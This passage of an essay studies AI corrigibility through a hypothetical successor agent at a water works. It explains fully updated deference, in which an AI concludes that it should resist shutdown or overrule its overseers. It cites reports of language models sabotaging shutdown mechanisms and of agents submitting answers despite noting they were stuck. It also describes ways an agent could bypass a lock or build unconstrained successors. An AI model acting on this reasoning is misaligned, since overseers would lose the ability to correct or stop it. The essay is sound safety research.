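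If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to stop on command, the human can order the safe option and then a shutdown. This earns 1 when the AI works and 0 when it's faulty, or 0.9 on average. The improvement disappears if the AI can find a path on which the shutdown button doesn't work.

The off-switch theorem is valid, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for when something else has failed, and those beliefs may be what failed. If a typing error made a successor start with all its weight on T1, it would calculate, correctly given that belief, that every question was a waste of time.

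### Fully updated deference

Now suppose that the successor starts with sensible beliefs and learns well. It may still stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn. People who work on AI alignment call this the problem of fully updated deference, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The designers give an AI three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3. It doesn't know which is right, but it believes that the humans do and that their behaviour depends on it.
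2. At first, the AI can only pursue one of the three, compromise between them, or let the humans shut it down and pursue the goal themselves. If the candidates are different enough, it prefers to be shut down. The humans may be less capable than the AI, but at least they will pursue the right goal.
3. There is another option. The AI can stay on, watch the humans until it knows which candidate is right, and then pursue that one itself. If it's more capable than they are, it expects this to go better.
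4. Eventually the AI has collected all the evidence it can get. Any doubt that remains averages out, and it behaves as if it had a single fixed utility function. If the humans now tell it to stop, it concludes that they are making a mistake.
5. An AI that can foresee step 4 has a reason to avoid being shut down today, because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its education.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. They write that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide.

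The 40 disputed releases show how the incentives change. For this comparison, suppose the successor can learn the true meaning without asking and without giving anything up, and that obeying the parent means following its answer on each release.

| What the successor does about the 40 releases | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts on its present weights | 17.4 |
| Obeys a parent that is always right | 38.4 |
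| Obeys a parent that is wrong 5 per cent of the time | 34.9 |
| Learns the meaning for itself, then decides | 38.4 |

A successor does much better by obeying even a slightly unreliable parent than by acting on its present weights. Compared with learning for itself, though, it gains nothing by obeying a perfect parent and loses 3.5 by obeying one that errs. If the operators ordered the successor to hand control back to a parent that errs, it would expect to lose 3.5 by complying, even before it had learned anything.

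The designers could try to prevent this by keeping the successor permanently uncertain, but it's hard to do that and keep the deference. Asking is only useful if the parent's behaviour reveals what the constraint means, and in that case the successor can learn the meaning and stop asking. A successor stuck at its original weights would release the thirty, hold the ten, and ignore anything the parent said.

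### A successor that can predict its parent

The successor may soon get this knowledge. If it has a complete copy of the parent, it can run the copy and ask it the question. This is fine if the copy is exact, since it gives the same answers as the original. It's riskier for the successor to build its own model of the parent, in its own concepts, and consult that instead.

Suppose the successor trusts such a model to be right 99.9 per cent of the time. When the model predicts that a release is allowed, checking with the real parent adds only 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 in expected value. The successor will stop asking if a question, including the delay, loses more value than that. Benavoli and colleagues prove the extreme case: a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, if sending messages loses any value.

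But the successor can't get the 99.9 per cent figure from the log, which contains no rulings on the disputed kinds of water. Only the real parent can show whether the model is right about those. Unfortunately, the more overconfident the successor is about its model, the less value it will see in asking.

The successor's model of its parent may also be too accurate. If it predicts everything the parent would say, it predicts the parent's mistakes too, and the successor has to decide which predictions to correct. No amount of data about the parent's behaviour is enough to decide this, because the successor also needs an account of what counts as a mistake.

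### Is the successor wrong to stop asking?

It's possible to accept all this and still not be very worried, because if the right meaning is among the candidates and the successor learns correctly, it will overrule its parent only when the parent is wrong, and fewer fish will die. On this view, fully updated deference comes down to two other problems. One is the old difficulty of giving an agent the right candidates to start with. The other is that developers competing to build capable systems may not take the trouble to keep those systems' beliefs accurate.

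This diagnosis seems right, but it's not very comforting after an ontology shift, when the right meaning can easily be missing from those the successor considers. A successor that settled on T1 because it never thought of oxygen will be as confident as one that settled on T1 correctly, and both will treat the parent's objection as a mistake. People want to be able to correct the successor because they can't tell which kind they have.

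Another reply is that no real agent will be fully updated for a long time. Until then, its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, and researchers can use the time to improve the candidates and the way it learns. It may also learn early on that being able to correct it is one of the things people want. This could be a good answer for an AI that is trying to learn everything humans value, but there is much less to learn about a single constraint. At the water works, two correct answers can remove all the uncertainty.

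*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes games in which one step is enough to leave a human unable to get what she wants. In one example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two more to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 1/4. She puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone sees that this move fits both shapes, raises the probability to just 0.4, and puts the last block on top. Starting on top would have ruled out her own shape, so neither move gets her what she wants.

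A robot that expects her to choose informative actions does better. It reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have started on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal if the human is highly rational and can signal each goal with a different action without penalty. They call this robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any candidate goal, whatever it believed at the start.

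This improves how an agent listens, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will continue to do so. After the first step, the robot acts as though it knows the goal, and if the true goal wasn't among the candidates, it is now certain of a wrong one. The successor also has to be careful about where it uses this reasoning. When the parent picks a case in order to teach, the choice is informative, but the log contains whatever water happened to come along, so the fact that it doesn't mention breakdown products isn't a hint.

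A more cautious plan is to let the successor learn what the constraint means before it controls any valves. If its starting beliefs are good enough for it to learn this on the job, it should be able to learn it beforehand too. People could then inspect its translation while the parent was still there to object.

### Letting the answer define the constraint

All of these replies treat the parent's answer as evidence about what "contaminated" really means. The designers could instead make the answer part of the constraint, as in "release disputed water only if the parent has said yes". The successor would then have to ask even if it knew everything about its parent and could predict a yes with complete confidence, much as a surgeon who is sure that a patient will consent still needs the consent.

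Benavoli and colleagues develop a similar idea for shutdown commands. In their model, a shutdown command makes shutdown what the human prefers. They first consider giving the robot a fixed bonus for complying, but enough work will outweigh any fixed bonus. For example, a bonus of 30 would lose to a plan with forty releases worth 1 each. So they give the robot a lexicographic preference, meaning that it compares plans first by whether they comply and considers the value of the work only to break ties. No amount of work can then outweigh a command, so learning more about the work doesn't change whether the robot complies.

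The order has to be built into how the agent chooses, because writing it into the instructions may not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and others in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions.

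Shutdown is also an unusually easy case. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, it's fairly clear what "shut down when told" requires, while a strict rule against killing anyone might stop a robot from ever driving a car. "Release tank 12 only after a yes" is about as clear as a shutdown command, but "Release nothing the parent would forbid" is less clear and has all the problems of prediction, since the successor must predict what the parent would forbid.

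The successor would lose a good deal under this rule. The parent's mistakes become binding, so the successor loses about 3.5 over the 40 releases if the parent errs 5 per cent of the time. Two questions are no longer enough, because a yes for one tank doesn't cover another. The successor needs 40 answers unless the parent rules on whole classes of water, and those classes would also need translating. The successor also has a motive to influence the answer, because a yes is worth 1 to it and a no is worth 0.

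The word "disputed" creates a more basic problem. A successor that has eliminated every candidate except T1 has no disagreements left, and so no disputed releases. It can obey the new rule perfectly and never ask again. To keep the successor asking as it learns, the rule has to depend on something other than the successor's own doubt. It could require a yes for any water unlike what the parent has already approved. By the full analysis and the fish test, that would mean 140 questions rather than 40. That is many more questions, but this version of the rule is the most likely to work when the successor is confidently wrong.

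### Passing on the habit of asking

The successor will eventually have a successor of its own. The rule "Ask your parent when you are uncertain" is itself a constraint, stated in the concepts of the agent that holds it, so this third agent will have to translate it into its own concepts.

It might take "when you are uncertain" to mean any of the following:

- when the candidate translations disagree
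- when the water is unlike anything the parent has ruled on
- when the parent would want a say

All three readings fit the record if the successor asked only about the 40 disputed releases. They predict different behavior if the third agent receives T1 alone. With one candidate there is no disagreement, so under the first reading the agent never asks. It won't ask what "uncertain" means either, because it isn't uncertain about that.

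"Parent" is ambiguous too. The third agent's parent is the successor, which can only report its own translation of the constraint. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the meaning, and mistakes never cancelled out, the meaning would have about a 77 per cent chance of surviving five handovers and about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. A rule that named the original agent or a human instead would avoid this accumulation of errors, but each new generation may think in concepts further from the respondent's. "Ask" is also ambiguous, since an agent could satisfy it by sending its question to an address that nobody reads.

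It's also not clear that the successor would pass the rule on. If it asks only because answers are informative, it will build the third agent to ask only if it expects the answers to be useful. A successor that has finished learning expects no new information from them, so it would sensibly install T1 without the questions. Utility indifference, the technique that Soares and colleagues tested, doesn't reliably prevent this. Carey shows that under a simple version, an agent keeps its shutdown mechanism if removing it would be a slight net loss, and removes it if the parts are slightly useful for something else. The same holds for the agents it builds.

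Making the answer part of the constraint helps only if the wording covers other agents. A successor told "do not release disputed water without a yes" could build a machine that releases it without one. "Let no disputed water leave the works without a yes" rules that out, but it also gives the successor a reason to stop a human operator from opening a valve.

Carey would put the last line of defence in a small module, separate from the rest of the system and simple enough for people to verify. At the water works, this could be a lock that opens a valve only when it receives a signed approval for that tank. The lock doesn't rely on a concept of contamination, so nothing in it needs translating when a new agent arrives. But somebody has to either decide which tanks need approval or approve all 1,000 releases, and an agent could bypass the lock by laying another pipe. Carey therefore adds that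 the agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if much of the agent's model is wrong. He thinks it's quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but he doesn't construct one.

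## How can the successor tell that its translation is uncertain?

So far, the successor at the water works has been given three candidate translations, a weight for each, and a list of the 40 releases on which they disagree. A real successor would have to work these out for itself. If it doesn't notice that its translation is uncertain, it will never ask, however good its rule for asking is. It also has to recognise what kind of doubt it has, because the parent may be able to explain a word without knowing what is in a particular tank.

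### Doubt about the water and doubt about the word

Suppose a sensor gives a 10 per cent chance that tank 3 contains a listed substance. T1, T2 and T3 all forbid the release if it does and allow it if it doesn't, so the release has a 10 per cent chance of being forbidden. A release with breakdown products has the same chance of being forbidden, because T2 and T3, which forbid it, have a combined weight of 0.10. A laboratory test would show whether the tank 3 release is forbidden, but it wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about breakdown products. Asking the parent would resolve that, but wouldn't help with tank 3.

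Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give a formula that separates these doubts. With the usual logarithmic loss, the expected loss of a prediction is

E_z[H(p_z)] + E_z[KL(p_z ‖ p)] + KL(p ‖ q)

Here z is what the user meant, p_z is the true distribution of outcomes given that meaning, p is the average of p_z over everything the user might have meant, and q is the model's prediction. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. E_z[H(p_z)] is the uncertainty that would remain after the user explained what they meant. E_z[KL(p_z ‖ p)] is the uncertainty that the explanation would remove, called specification uncertainty. KL(p ‖ q) is the model's error, which better training can reduce.

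Tank 3 and the release with breakdown products both have a total uncertainty of 0.47 bits. An explanation would remove all of the uncertainty for the release but none of it for tank 3.

Vashurin and colleagues tested this on language models with questions like "Who won the race?", which doesn't specify the race. One test used 1,000 pairs of questions, each with an intact question and a damaged one that left out necessary information. With a small Gemma model, specification uncertainty ranked a damaged question above an intact one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other two terms did so 54 and 52 per cent of the time. On another set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, specification uncertainty scored only 66 per cent. The measure works, but a successor that relied on it alone would miss many ambiguous constraints.

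Both kinds of doubt can affect the same release. Suppose a tank contains no listed substance but has an even chance of containing breakdown products. With no further information, releasing its contents has a slightly negative expected value, so the successor holds them. A laboratory test would raise the expected value to 0.5, an answer from the parent would raise it to 0.9, and both together would raise it to 0.95. If the test is cheap, the successor should run it first, because half the time it will find no breakdown products and the successor won't need to ask.

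The formula assumes that the user meant something definite. If the people who listed the 40 substances never thought about what those substances break down into, and nothing else they believed or wanted settles the question, then there is no fact about whether "contaminated" covers this water. The middle place in de Blanc's corridor was a similar case.

In that case, T1's weight of 0.90 can at most be a forecast of what the respondent will decide, not the probability that T1 is right. The successor should still hold the water and ask, but the respondent would now be making a rule instead of reporting one, so it should ask someone with the authority to make it. If two overseers disagree about a definite meaning, at least one is mistaken, and the successor can weigh their answers as evidence. If the meaning was never definite, averaging their answers makes little sense and somebody has to choose.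 The successor may be unable to tell which situation it is in, because the answers look the same in both.

### Disagreement and low confidence

The most obvious way for the successor to detect doubt about meaning is to compare the candidates, as it has done so far. It has to compare them one by one, because the average can look equally uncertain whether all the candidates are uncertain or they are confident in different answers. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately on the same task. For tank 3, each candidate gives a 10 per cent chance that the release is forbidden. For the breakdown products, T1 gives 0 per cent and the other two give 100.

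A successor that learned its concepts from data might use an ensemble instead of a list of translations, but models with the same training tend to agree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a case where the data leave two possibilities open, so half the members of a good ensemble would favour each one. Under the paper's assumptions, training instead pushes every member towards the same compromise, and their disagreement disappears while the real uncertainty stays as large as before. At the water works, every member would give breakdown products a 10 per cent chance of being forbidden, and the successor would mistake its uncertainty about what the word means for uncertainty about the water.

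This also happens in practice. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that models with different random starting points learned nearly the same function, and that their predictions stayed similar even when the data changed and their errors grew. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that, in ensembles that predict how a robot will move, training the members independently made the ensemble about half as overconfident as one whose members shared some of their parts. But when the independently trained ensemble predicted a hundred steps ahead, ranges that should have contained the true value about 68 per cent of the time contained it only 15 per cent of the time.

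A simpler detector is the successor's confidence in its chosen action. Many agents give each available action a probability, and can ask a question when the chosen action's probability is low. But this measures whether the agent knows what to do given its understanding of the task, which may be wrong. A successor that has only T1 will give "release" a probability near 1 even when the water is full of breakdown products.

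*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a user telling a robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". The robot considers several movements, all of which put the block in the right-hand hole. If it simply asks a vision-language model which option fits the instruction, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole and does not account for the possibility that the user is left-handed.

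### Novelty and prediction sets

A novelty score measures how far a new input is from the inputs the agent has received before. It generalizes the closeness rule, so it also depends on what the agent measures. A score based on everything the sensors record will flag breakdown products, but it may also flag a new brand of pipe.

Novelty is still worth measuring separately. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats whether a model still applies to new data as its own kind of uncertainty, and warns that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data from the same source as the training data. The uncertainty estimate from such a method may not rise when the source changes, which is when a successor most needs an accurate estimate.

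The last of the four detectors is a prediction set with a calibrated error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used one in a system called KnowNo. One of their examples is a robot that has to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. It works like this:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
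2. The language model gives each option a score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cutoff comes from a method called conformal prediction. The designers collect example situations, 400 in this case, and label the right option in each. They set the cutoff low enough that the right option passes it in the desired proportion of situations, such as 85 per cent, with a small correction because the sample is finite. In new situations of the same kind, the prediction set will contain the right option at least that often.

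This works even if the language model's scores are poor. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, and KnowNo still reached its target by asking for help more often, in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67. In a test with a robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo and a simpler method both made the right plan 87 per cent of the time, but KnowNo needed help less often, in 67 per cent of cases compared with 81.

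The guarantee assumes that the new situations come from the same distribution as the examples and that the person gives the right answer. The successor at the water works can't rely on the first assumption. Suppose it calibrates its cutoff on 400 old cases from the parent's log, aiming for 99 per cent, and gets 0.85. For a release with breakdown products, "allowed" scores 0.90 and "forbidden" scores 0.10. Only "allowed" passes, so the successor releases the water without asking. It does the same with the other thirty disputed releases, where "allowed" scores 0.98.

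If T2 is right, this breaks the constraint ten times in 1,000 releases. That 1 per cent error rate is exactly the successor's target, yet the successor got every release with breakdown products wrong. The guarantee applies to the average over all situations, so it can hold even if the successor always fails on one rare type of water. If T3 is right, the error rate is 4 per cent and the guarantee no longer holds, but the successor can't tell this from the log because the log contains no such water.

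### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how these detectors can fail together. An agent starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the far right and mostly ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The training levels fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, much as the parent's log fits T1, T2 and T3.

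Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 different levels with the coin moved. At any moment, it could ask the expert and take the action the expert recommended. They compared methods at the same rate of asking instead of penalizing the agent for each request.

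They first tried five measures of the agent's confidence:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the probability of the action it actually chose
- the raw score, or logit, behind its most likely action
- the logit behind the action it actually chose
- the entropy of all its action probabilities

The thresholds came from values recorded on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask when its top probability fell within the lowest fifth of those values.

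All five measures did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked when it had reached the far wall. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, though the coin's position was the real change from training. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have become unsure only when the level failed to end as expected. By then it had already run past the coin. At the water works, this would be like asking about a release after opening the valve.

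They then tried a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to fit the training inputs inside the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. On raw images, it barely beat the confidence measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better with the agent's latent features, the numbers that the agent's network computes from the image. Even then, whether the agent asked did not correlate with whether the coin appeared in the middle.

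An agent that asked for help at random did significantly better than all five confidence measures and about as well as the novelty detectors. The researchers suspect this is because a random asker spreads its questions over the level, so it gets some help before it reaches the coin. The result suggests that an agent's own sense of doubt may not be enough to tell it when to ask.

Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for deciding when to ask, using the test levels directly, to see how much better an agent could do. Designers usually can't do this in practice. One policy took the raw image as input, and the other took only the agent's latent features. Both did far better than the other methods and even beat the expert playing alone.

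| What the asking policy saw | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's own features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with the raw image learned to ask about the coin. The policy with the agent's features asked near ledges instead, whether or not there was a coin. This worked well because many coins were on ledges, and the expert could guide the agent to the correct landing spot. From this difference, Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. During training, the agent could earn its reward by going right, so it didn't need to learn what a coin was. If they're right, no detector that relies on those features can register that the coin has moved.

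Other evidence partly supports this. Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimates of their agent's critic, the part that predicts future reward. But the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. So an agent trained this way may represent the coin weakly. That seems safer than concluding that it doesn't represent the coin at all, though the distinction makes little difference to a detector that has to find the representation. The ledge strategy may also have worked so well that the second policy had little to gain from using whatever trace of the coin there was.

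### A meaning that isn't on the list

A successor can have the same problem with a constraint. If it learned its work from cases where only the 40 listed substances mattered, it may have kept few features for detecting anything else.

Suppose there is a fourth meaning, T4, under which water is contaminated if it can make people ill. T4 fits the parent's log because all the listed substances make people ill and the parent never had to rule on water that was dangerous for any other reason. Suppose also that 50 of the 960 agreed releases carry bacteria that are harmless to fish but make swimmers ill. T1, T2 and T3 allow these 50 releases, but T4 forbids them.

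| Detector | Release with breakdown products | Release with bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among T1, T2 and T3 | hold and ask | release |
| Confidence below 0.95 | hold and ask | release |
| Novelty on a chemical analysis and a fish test | hold and ask | release |
| Prediction set calibrated on the log | release | release |

If T4 is right, the 960 releases are worth 910 − 1,000 = −90, so releasing nothing would have been better for the river. The successor expects them to be worth 960. It is completely confident about the 50 releases with bacteria, and less confident about each of the 40 it is holding.

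The agreement between the three candidates is weak evidence here, because the successor built them all from the same log and the same world model. Ren and colleagues had this problem with a comparison method that gave a language model the same choice in 20 different prompts. In some situations, the model never picked the right option, so that option got a probability of zero. More of the same data won't help either, because T4 would still be missing if the parent added another million cases of ordinary water to its log. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out that if the truth lies outside the models a learner can represent, even the best of those models may be wrong after infinite training data.

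Adding a fifth possibility, "some meaning I haven't thought of", as KnowNo does with its extra option, would not by itself let the successor pick out the 50 releases with bacteria. The successor has to decide what an unknown meaning would forbid, and if it assumes the worst, that meaning might forbid any release. With a weight of 0.04 on this possibility, an agreed release is still worth 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, so the successor makes all 960. With a weight of 0.05, each is worth 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, so it holds them all. It could pick out the 50 by giving the unknown meaning more weight for unusual water, but then it needs a novelty score that includes bacteria.

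A cruder method, based on the random asker from CoinRun, doesn't depend on the successor's concepts. Before making any of the 960 agreed releases, the successor could pick 48 of them (5 per cent) at random and send them to a respondent who can recognise the bacteria. The sample would have about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50 dangerous releases. If the respondent said that even one release was forbidden, that would prove all three candidates wrong. If only five releases carried the bacteria, the chance would fall to about 23 per cent, so random checks find common mistakes much more reliably than rare ones. I still expect them to be worth using alongside the other detectors, because they can find mistakes that the successor has no concept for.

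### Learning when to ask

Newer work has improved on fixed thresholds, though mostly for agents that lack a skill rather than a concept. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the CoinRun work to 19 environments, including mazes, other video games and simulated robot arms. They compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take control back. The agent never interacts with the expert during training, so the designers can't tune its thresholds on real requests for help.

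Danesh and colleagues choose the threshold through a rehearsal. They train a weaker copy of the agent on only a few tasks, let the original agent play the expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair. Methods that used the rehearsal did best in 14 of the 19 environments. Replacing it with a perfect test of each method made little difference in most environments, so the rehearsal seems to be a good guide. However, they left out environments where they couldn't make the weaker copy resemble the agent's real situation closely enough.

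The methods still need much improvement. None did best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency again did surprisingly well. In ten environments, a policy trained on the test setting did substantially better. Policies trained this way worked better in 15 of the 19 environments when their inputs included the raw observations than when they used only the agent's own features or action probabilities. We would expect this if the CoinRun explanation applies more widely.

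A water works could adapt the rehearsal to test whether the successor notices missing concepts. The designers could remove every case involving mercury from the log, let a copy of the successor form its translations from the rest, and see whether it asks when it first encounters mercury. If it doesn't ask, its detectors are too weak, but if it does, the test shows only that it can notice a kind of gap the designers thought of.

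Yuan and colleagues improve on KnowNo by having the robot respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. It acts if one movement clearly fits the instruction, asks a question if several could fit, and asks a person to correct its movements if none does. Before scoring the options, a vision-language model lists what the user might have meant, such as "left-handed" and "right-handed", and estimates how likely each meaning is. Doing this first leads the model to give due weight to the option that none of the robot's movements is right.

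The robot then needed human input on 6% of its steps when it moved a cup, compared with 16% for a robot that asked whenever the members of an ensemble disagreed. When it inserted a block, the figures were 5% and 26%. Ensemble disagreement raises many false alarms here because there are several good ways to grasp a cup. The trials were small, with 40 runs for each task. "None of the above" meant that no available movement carried out the instruction, not that none of the listed meanings was right. If the model had listed only the user's handedness and the user had meant something else, the extra option might not have helped.

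A system can also learn from experience when help is useful. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a model to predict when a robot needs help from how its uncertainty changes over time, and this works best with detailed labels of when help was needed. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses records of earlier missions to train a tunnel-exploring robot to predict how well it would do alone and how much a person's advice would help. The paper reports that, in simulations and a user study, this method led to better exploration and fewer unnecessary requests than a fixed threshold, with more support for novices and no loss for experts.

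But the robot is rewarded for progress it can measure, in this case the area it has explored. A successor that learned from the water works' own records would gradually learn not to ask, because in those records a forbidden release looks like progress, a question looks like a delay, and nothing shows that the question would have prevented any harm. To use this method safely, the designers would have to base the successor's reward on later rulings about what it released.

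It may be better to correct the misunderstanding during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such levels. An adversary looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and the agent trains on those. The paper proves that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization on any level the adversary can choose. In experiments, practical versions were more robust than ordinary training, though they still sometimes failed.

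This requires levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one, and a reliable reward on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that other assumptions may be needed if no such levels are available before deployment, and point to work on asking for help. At the water works, an adversary could generate unusual water for the parent or a human to rule on before the handover. It would soon find breakdown products, and probably water with too little oxygen. But if its simulator modelled only chemicals and fish, the adversary would never produce the bacteria.

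## Do current language-model agents ask when they should?

Most of the agents in the CoinRun line of experiments played video games or moved robot arms. Agents built on language models now write software and do office tasks, and they can ask questions in plain English at any time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a tool for asking its user questions. Several research groups have measured whether such agents ask at the right moments, and until recently the agents mostly did not.

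### Tasks with holes in them

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could usually do and changed them so that an agent could hardly ever finish one without asking. Half the tasks are repairs to real software, and the other half involve turning an English question into SQL, a language for searching databases. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value (how short is a "quick" pit stop?), an ambiguous phrase ("countries in the Middle East"), or two conflicting instructions.

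Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 per cent of the gaps when it had to ask its questions from the description of a database task alone, and 61 per cent when it could explore the database.

The agent puts its questions to a "human", which is really a language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The score for asking, called ASK-F1, combines two fractions:

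- Precision: the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap.
- Recall: the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking.

ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An agent that asks fifty questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent.

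Trinh and colleagues tested four models and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct. With full information, the models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks overall. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent.

| Model | Database tasks solved: full information / must ask | Software tasks solved: full information / must ask | Recall: database / software | Precision: database / software |
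|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 5.3% | 67.3% / 2.0% | 14.0% / 23.5% | 55.3% / 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 17.3% | 67.3% / 1.3% | 22.7% / 27.0% | 54.3% / 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 35.3% | 84.7% / 5.3% | 59.2% / 36.2% | 35.6% / 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 39.3% | 69.1% / 9.4% | 61.2% / 34.6% | 54.3% / 26.3% |

The fall in success makes the agents' asking look worse than it was, because an agent has to find every gap to solve a task. If an agent independently finds each gap 61 per cent of the time, it finds all four in about 14 per cent of attempts, and at least one of three attempts succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. That is close to Claude's result on the database tasks, so Claude asked about most of the gaps there and still failed most of the tasks. The GPT models, however, did ask very little.

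The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually didn't notice that anything was missing. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reports that this happened in 45 per cent of one class of Claude's failures (nine cases out of twenty) in runs where Claude had no way to ask. When Claude could ask, it still happened in eight cases out of twenty. The samples are small, but they suggest that an agent can notice a gap and still not ask about it.

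### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it received a bonus equal to the share of the gaps it had found. They trained it on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 new tasks from each domain.

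*HiL-Bench*, a short account on Scale AI's blog (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that a model's ASK-F1 score rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks after training. The model also solved more tasks. Training on only one type of task improved its questions on the other type too.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. That may be right, but the test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Every task in the benchmark has gaps, so a model can improve in both domains just by learning to expect them. The penalty discourages careless questions, but the model can't learn from any of these tasks that it should sometimes ask nothing.

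The training also requires designers to list the gaps in advance. Designers at the water works could reward the successor for asking about breakdown products only if they had already thought of them, and they couldn't reward it for asking about bacteria that nobody had considered.

Newer models have done much better than the original four. Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 in October 2026, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The scores are unlabelled, but they are probably percentages of tasks solved, because Claude Opus 4.6's score of 24.33 in an earlier ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* matches its overall success rate. If so, the range of 4 to 24 per cent is badly out of date.

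It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from better judgement about when to ask. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar ones. Scale AI runs the ranking, and Meta bought a 49 per cent nonvoting stake in the company in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). An independent test would be more convincing, though neither fact shows that the scores are wrong.

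ASK-F1 is also a poor guide to whether an agent will keep a constraint. Suppose the successor asks one question about breakdown products and one about dead fish, but misses the bacteria that make swimmers ill. Both questions are on target and it has found two of the three gaps, so it scores 80 per cent. A more careful successor asks the same two questions and sends 48 random checks, three of which concern water with bacteria. It finds all three gaps, but only five of its fifty questions are on target, so it scores 18 per cent. For a constraint, recall matters much more than precision, as long as the respondent keeps reading the questions.

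### Stopping before acting

An agent that asked about everything would also be useless, but every task in HiL-Bench calls for at least one question. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents act when they shouldn't and whether they hold back when they should act. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one detail that makes it wrong to act in one of them, such as a missing parameter, an ambiguous instruction, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. The agent must get both tasks right to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

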